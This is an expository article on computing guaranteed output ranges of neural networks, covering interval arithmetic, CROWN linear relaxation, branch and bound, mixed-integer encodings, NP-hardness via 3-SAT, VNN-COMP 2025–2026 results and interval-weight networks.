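In the running example, the fitted model is y = 1.05x. If the input is 4, give or take 0.1, the model's output lies between 4.095 and 4.305. *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (Faza, Wauters and colleagues, 2026) calls passing a known input uncertainty through a fixed model uncertainty propagation. The resulting range is much narrower than the textbook prediction interval of 3.09 to 5.31 because it leaves out the noise in the next measurement and the possibility that the model is wrong. For example, a network that outputs 7 for every input has a range of zero width, even if its predictions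 are bad.

Such a range is useful when an output can do damage. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, cite commands that lock a robot's arm or push a car's throttle past its limit. They computed that one network with 500 hidden units, trained to stabilise a simulated system, outputs a control signal between −2.69 and 3.00 for every state in the region they considered.

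### One network, many straight pieces

Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then replaces a negative sum with zero:

relu(z) = max(z, 0).

If a unit's sum has the same sign for every input in the region, the unit either always outputs zero or always passes the sum on unchanged. Otherwise the unit is undecided. Once we fix the sign of every undecided unit, the whole network is linear, so a linear program can find its lowest and highest outputs.

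With k undecided units there are 2ᵏ combinations of signs, so the network can have up to 2ᵏ linear pieces, though it often has far fewer. In a network with one input and one hidden layer, each unit changes sign at most once, so there are at most k + 1 pieces. With more inputs and layers, the number of pieces can grow very quickly, and 300 undecided units allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

A network with two units is enough to compare the methods:

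f(x) = relu(x + 1) − relu(x), for x from −1 to 1.

The sum x + 1 is never negative here, so only relu(x) needs to be split into cases. For negative x the network outputs x + 1, and for positive x it outputs x + 1 − x = 1. The exact range is therefore 0 to 1.

### Even a rough answer is hard

Computing the range of a fixed network's output is provably hard, though nobody has proved the same for computing a network's full conformal set. In 2017, Katz and colleagues showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network can violate a given limit on its output. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, prove that even an approximate range is hard to find, although many other hard optimization problems have fast approximate solutions.

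Suppose a network's inputs and output all lie between 0 and 1, and the task is to compute both ends of its output range to within a tolerance δ. If δ is at least ½, the task is trivial, because ½ is always within ½ of both ends. For any smaller δ, it is NP-hard. For example, if a network predicts prices between $0 and $1,000,000, answering $500,000 for both ends is never wrong by more than $500,000, but guaranteeing an error of at most $499,000 for every such network is NP-hard.

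The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a formula such as (A or not B or C) and (not A or B or D). Wang and colleagues build the network as follows:

1. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1, and "not" becomes 1 − x.
2. A steep function counts a term as true only if its value is above 0.6.
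3. Each of the k clauses produces a value between 1/(2k) and 1/k if at least one of its terms is clearly true, and −1 or less if none is.
4. The network adds up the clause values and applies another steep function. The output is above ½ + δ if the total is at least ½, and below ½ − δ if the total is zero or negative.

If some assignment satisfies all k clauses, the total reaches ½. A single failed clause contributes −1, and the other clauses can't offset it because together they add less than 1. Inputs between 0 and 1 don't change this, since x and 1 − x can't both be above 0.6. Any input with a high output can therefore be converted into a satisfying assignment.

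The highest output is thus above ½ + δ if the puzzle has a solution and at most ½ − δ if it has none. An estimate within δ of the maximum is therefore above ½ exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The argument works for ReLUs and most other common units, because combinations of them can form steep functions.

This theorem concerns the worst case, and few trained networks resemble a logic puzzle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical use for the construction. The competition includes 100 ReLU networks built from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. The answers are known in advance, so the networks reveal errors in the competing software.

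### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest method pushes an interval through the network one layer at a time. If a layer's inputs have midpoints μ and half-widths r, its weighted sums have

midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r,

where W holds the weights, b the constants, and |W| the weights without their signs. Applying relu to both ends of each interval gives the inputs to the next layer. This takes about as much work as two ordinary predictions.

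In the example, relu(x + 1) lies between 0 and 2 and relu(x) between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic gets the lower bound on their difference by subtracting the highest value of relu(x) from the lowest value of relu(x + 1), and the upper bound by subtracting the lowest from the highest. The resulting range, −1 to 2, is guaranteed to contain every output but is three times as wide as the exact range. The output could reach 2 only if x were 1 in relu(x + 1) and at most 0 in relu(x). In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

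The looseness of the bounds depends on how the network expresses the function. For inputs from −1 to 1, the example equals 1 − relu(−x), where x appears only once, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range, 0 to 1. More generally, Wang and colleagues prove that every continuous function on a bounded region has an approximating network whose interval bounds are as close as desired to the function's exact range on every box of inputs. Their construction needs exponentially many units, and their hardness result implies that no efficient construction exists in general, assuming that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution. Developers who need tight bounds therefore often include the network's interval bounds in the training loss.

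### Linear relaxation

Interval arithmetic forgets that both units depend on the same x. Linear relaxation keeps track of this by bounding each undecided unit between two straight lines. If the unit's sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l),

for any slope α from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the relu curve. Below the curve, many lines fit equally well, so the analyst can choose the slope.

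For relu(x) in the example, the upper line is (x + 1)/2. The network's output is x + 1 − relu(x), so it is at least x + 1 − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2, which is never below 0. For the other end, the output is at most

x + 1 − αx = 1 + (1 − α)x ≤ 2 − α.

A slope of 0 gives the range 0 to 2, and a slope of 1 gives the exact range, 0 to 1. The CROWN method carries such lines through the whole network, so terms in the same input can cancel. Its extension, α-CROWN, improves the slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a guaranteed bound, so the bound still holds if the user stops the search early.

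CROWN needs an interval for each unit's sum before it can draw the lines, so it repeats the calculation layer by layer. On a small network, Faza and colleagues found that CROWN took 0.02 seconds and interval arithmetic 0.001, and that CROWN needed substantially more memory.

Sometimes no choice of slopes is good enough. Consider

g(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5), for x from −1 to 1.

For x between −1 and 1, the exact range of relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5) is 0 to 0.5. A linear relaxation, which bounds each relu between two lines, gives −0.25 to 0.75 even with the best slopes for the lower lines. At x = 0.5, the upper line for relu(x) is at 0.75 and relu(x − 0.5) is zero, so the relaxation allows an output of 0.75.

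### Splitting until the bounds meet

Branch and bound closes this gap by splitting the problem into smaller cases, as the mixed-integer solvers described earlier do. For g, we can split on the sign of x. If x is negative, both units output zero and so does g. If x is positive, relu(x) is x, and the upper line for relu(x − 0.5) becomes x/2. The relaxation now gives 0 to 0.5, which is exact. Two undecided units allow four combinations of signs, but one split was enough because fixing one sign often determines others.

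Splitting helps fully only if the program combines the linear terms before bounding them. In the original example, the output for positive x is (x + 1) − x, which equals 1. Interval arithmetic bounds x + 1 between 1 and 2 and x between 0 and 1 separately, so it still allows an output of 2. Cutting the input range from 0 to 1 into 100 equal pieces lowers the upper bound to 1.01. With five inputs, 100 pieces each would make ten billion boxes, so programs usually split on the signs of units instead when a network has many inputs, as image classifiers do.

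A mixed-integer program hands the splitting to a general solver. For each undecided unit, the analyst adds a yes-or-no variable t. To represent z = relu(x), Dutta and colleagues use

z ≥ x, z ≥ 0, z ≤ x + Mt and z ≤ M(1 − t).

Setting t = 0 forces z to equal x, and setting t = 1 forces z to be zero. M is any number at least as large as the largest possible absolute value of x. Its value doesn't affect the final answer but can greatly affect how long the solver takes. Solvers start by allowing fractional values of t. In the example, this gives a lower bound of 0, which is exact, if M = 1, but −4.5 if M = 10. It therefore helps to find a small M first, using interval arithmetic or linear relaxation.

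The table compares the methods on both small networks.

| Method | Range of f | Range of g | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −1 to 2 | −0.5 to 1 | About two predictions |
| Linear relaxation, slope 0 | 0 to 2 | −0.5 to 1 | A backward calculation for each layer |
| Linear relaxation, best slopes | 0 to 1 | −0.25 to 0.75 | The same, repeated while the slopes improve |
| Branch and bound or mixed-integer programming | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | Exponential in the worst case |

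### How long exact ranges take

Allowing a small tolerance can shorten the computation. Sherlock, the program by Dutta and colleagues, returns a range that contains every output and is at most 0.001 too wide at each end. To find the upper end, it climbs from a random input to a local maximum, then uses a mixed-integer solver to check whether any input gives an output at least 0.001 higher. If so, it climbs again from that input. Starting from x = −0.5 in the example, it would climb from an output of 0.5 to 1, find that no input reaches 1.001, and report 1.001 as the upper end. The local search quickly raises the inner bound, and the solver is needed mainly to rule out higher outputs.

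On networks trained to imitate functions of two inputs, Sherlock took 1.9 seconds with 100 units and just under ten minutes with 1,500. But it solved none of 100 random networks with ten inputs and 250 units within 20 minutes when half of the weights were nonzero. When only 5% were nonzero, it solved 99 of 100, in an average of 6.7 seconds. Hardware and software have improved a lot since 2017, but the comparison still shows that the number of units alone is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to solve.

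Bounds often need to be only tight enough to settle a question. Dutta and colleagues bounded a digit recogniser's scores for an image of a 5 in which a block of 50 pixels could change. The score for "5" never fell below 9.62, and no other digit's score rose above 5.71. The label therefore stays the same however those pixels change, and tighter bounds aren't needed to show this.

### The verification competition

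Researchers compare programs on questions of this kind at VNN-COMP, an annual competition. Each task consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property of the output and a time limit. A program earns points if it proves that the property holds for every input in the set or finds an input that violates it. Such a program can also find a range by bisection, testing whether the output is always below c for different values of c.

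*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. The 2026 competition had 13 programs and 24 regular benchmarks, with networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor, won, solving 3,164 of 3,373 tasks (94%). Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

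The 2026 results also give a rough idea of how much splitting adds. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples by gradient steps and then tries linear relaxation without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, close to the winner's 1,182, but proved only 544 properties, compared with the winner's 1,982. Part of the gap arose because SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor and entered fewer benchmarks. Still, the results fit the idea that finding an extreme output is usually easier than proving that no output is more extreme.

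Some networks are slow to verify even when they were trained to make verification easier. For one benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers with 10,000 images each, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks. Of two classifiers that differed only in width, the wider one labelled more images correctly (85.4% compared with 83.5%), but the program could prove for fewer images that small changes to the pixels would not alter the label (60.3% compared with 66.0%).

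Given these figures, either network could be the more robust one, because the program timed out on 14.3% of images for the wider network and 6.6% for the narrower one. The wider network is therefore robust on between 60.3% and 74.6% of images, and the narrower one on between 66.0% and 72.6%.

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. The organizers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN had one. Computers round every number they store, while most of the mathematics assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding can change the result in borderline cases. One entry, SobolBox, reports a property as proved when an extensive search finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that this is unsound, since a search gives only inner bounds. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that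 a separate program can check.

### Networks with interval weights

An interval neural network has an interval for each weight instead of a single number. The simplest example is a line through the origin whose slope can be anything from 0.9 to 1.2. If the input is between 3.9 and 4.1, the output is between 3.51 and 4.92.

*Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) uses interval weights to shrink a network that is too large for an exact solver. The method merges several units of a layer into one and gives each merged connection an interval from the smallest to the largest original weight, multiplied by the number of units merged at the connection's source. For example, if two units feed into two others with weights 7, 8, 10 and 11, the merged connection gets the interval from 14 to 22. The weights are doubled because the merged source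 unit replaces two units whose contributions were added together.

The smaller network's range always contains that of the original. A mixed-integer solver can handle the smaller network without extra variables for the weights, because ReLU outputs are never negative, so the lowest weights always give the lowest sum. Merging makes the range less precise, especially when the merged units behave differently. If we merge the two units of f, whose output weights are 1 and −1, the merged connection has a weight between −2 and 2, and the range grows from [0, 1] to [−4, 4].

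Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal tested this on a network for avoiding aircraft collisions, with six layers of 50 units. The solver never finished on the original network, but it did finish when units were merged. Keeping more units lowered the upper bound but steeply increased the solving time. The upper bound also depended on which units were merged, varying by a factor of two over 30 random groupings into the smallest network they tried.

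Interval weights can also provide an uncertainty score. An analyst widens the weights of a trained network until its output ranges contain the training outputs, then uses the width of the output range at a new input as the score. In the running example, this again gives slopes from 0.9 to 1.2, so the score at input x is 0.3x. The score rises from 1.2 at input 4 to 12 at input 40, which is sensible because input 40 is far from the data.

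However, the score is zero at input 0, even though there are no observations there either. It is also higher at input 3, where there is one observation, than at 0.5, where there is none. This is because the width depends on the size of the numbers that the weights multiply, and not directly on how much data is nearby. In a ReLU network, when a unit outputs zero, the uncertainty in its outgoing weights adds nothing to the width. The score therefore needs to be checked on held-out cases, as other widths do.

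Giving each weight its own interval also loses the dependence between weights. For example, the straight lines, with any intercept, that pass within 0.5 of all three observations predict values from 3.35 to 5.35 at input 4. Among these lines, the intercept ranges from −0.85 to 1.15 and the slope from 0.55 to 1.55. An interval network with those two weights gives 1.35 to 7.35 at input 4, a range three times as wide. Its upper bound combines the highest slope with the highest intercept, although no line in the set has both.

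### Learning to predict the range

Engineers sometimes need thousands of ranges, such as one for every point on a simulated bridge. Faza and colleagues train networks that take the ends of the input interval and return the ends of the output interval directly. They compare four main designs. The simplest is an ordinary network with two inputs for each variable and two outputs, trained on squared error at both ends plus a penalty if the lower end exceeds the upper. Two others are networks trained so that their interval-arithmetic or CROWN bounds match the known output intervals. The fourth has trainable interval weights.

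On a noisy curve with one input, these designs took between 0.001 and 0.2 seconds to produce their predictions. The comparison method, which searches an ordinary network for the lowest and highest output in each interval, took about 217 seconds. It uses a local search, which is slow here and gives only inner bounds rather than exact ones, so the speed-up over a good verification program would probably be much smaller.

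The table shows results with 100 training intervals. Coverage here is the average share of the true output interval that the predicted interval contained, and relative width is the predicted width divided by the true width.

| Design | Coverage | Relative width |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with two outputs | 90.5% | 1.01 |
| Interval-arithmetic bounds | 81.4% | 0.93 |
| CROWN bounds | 67.0% | 0.73 |
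| Interval weights | 92.8% | 1.04 |

None of these designs guarantees that its range contains the true one. Interval arithmetic and CROWN give guaranteed bounds on the outputs of the trained network, but not on the behavior of the physical system it imitates, which is what the engineer cares about. The ordinary network with two outputs lacks even the first guarantee, since nothing forces its two outputs to enclose anything.

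The ranking also changed with the problem. On a simulation of fluid flowing through a porous material, with 750 training cases, interval weights had the lowest coverage of the four designs, at 71.6%, and CROWN bounds had the highest, at 94.1%. The CROWN intervals were about 50% wider than the true ones.

Training on intervals also requires examples with known output intervals, which engineers seldom have. Faza and colleagues made intervals from ordinary data by grouping nearby points and taking the lowest and highest output in each group. With 100 such intervals from the noisy curve, coverage fell to between 34% and 55%, and the predicted ranges were about half as wide as the true ones. One likely reason is that a few sampled points are unlikely to include the true extremes, so the networks learned from intervals that were already too narrow.

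Faza and colleagues suggest, as future work, combining learned intervals with statistical calibration. As in split conformal prediction, an engineer could take held-out cases with exact output intervals, measure how far each true interval extends beyond the predicted one, and widen new predictions by a suitable quantile of those distances. The widened interval would contain the whole true interval with, say, 90% probability, provided that new cases resemble the held-out ones. NNV, one of the programs in the 2026 competition, already uses a conformal method for networks too large for its other techniques, and its guarantee in those cases is also only probabilistic.
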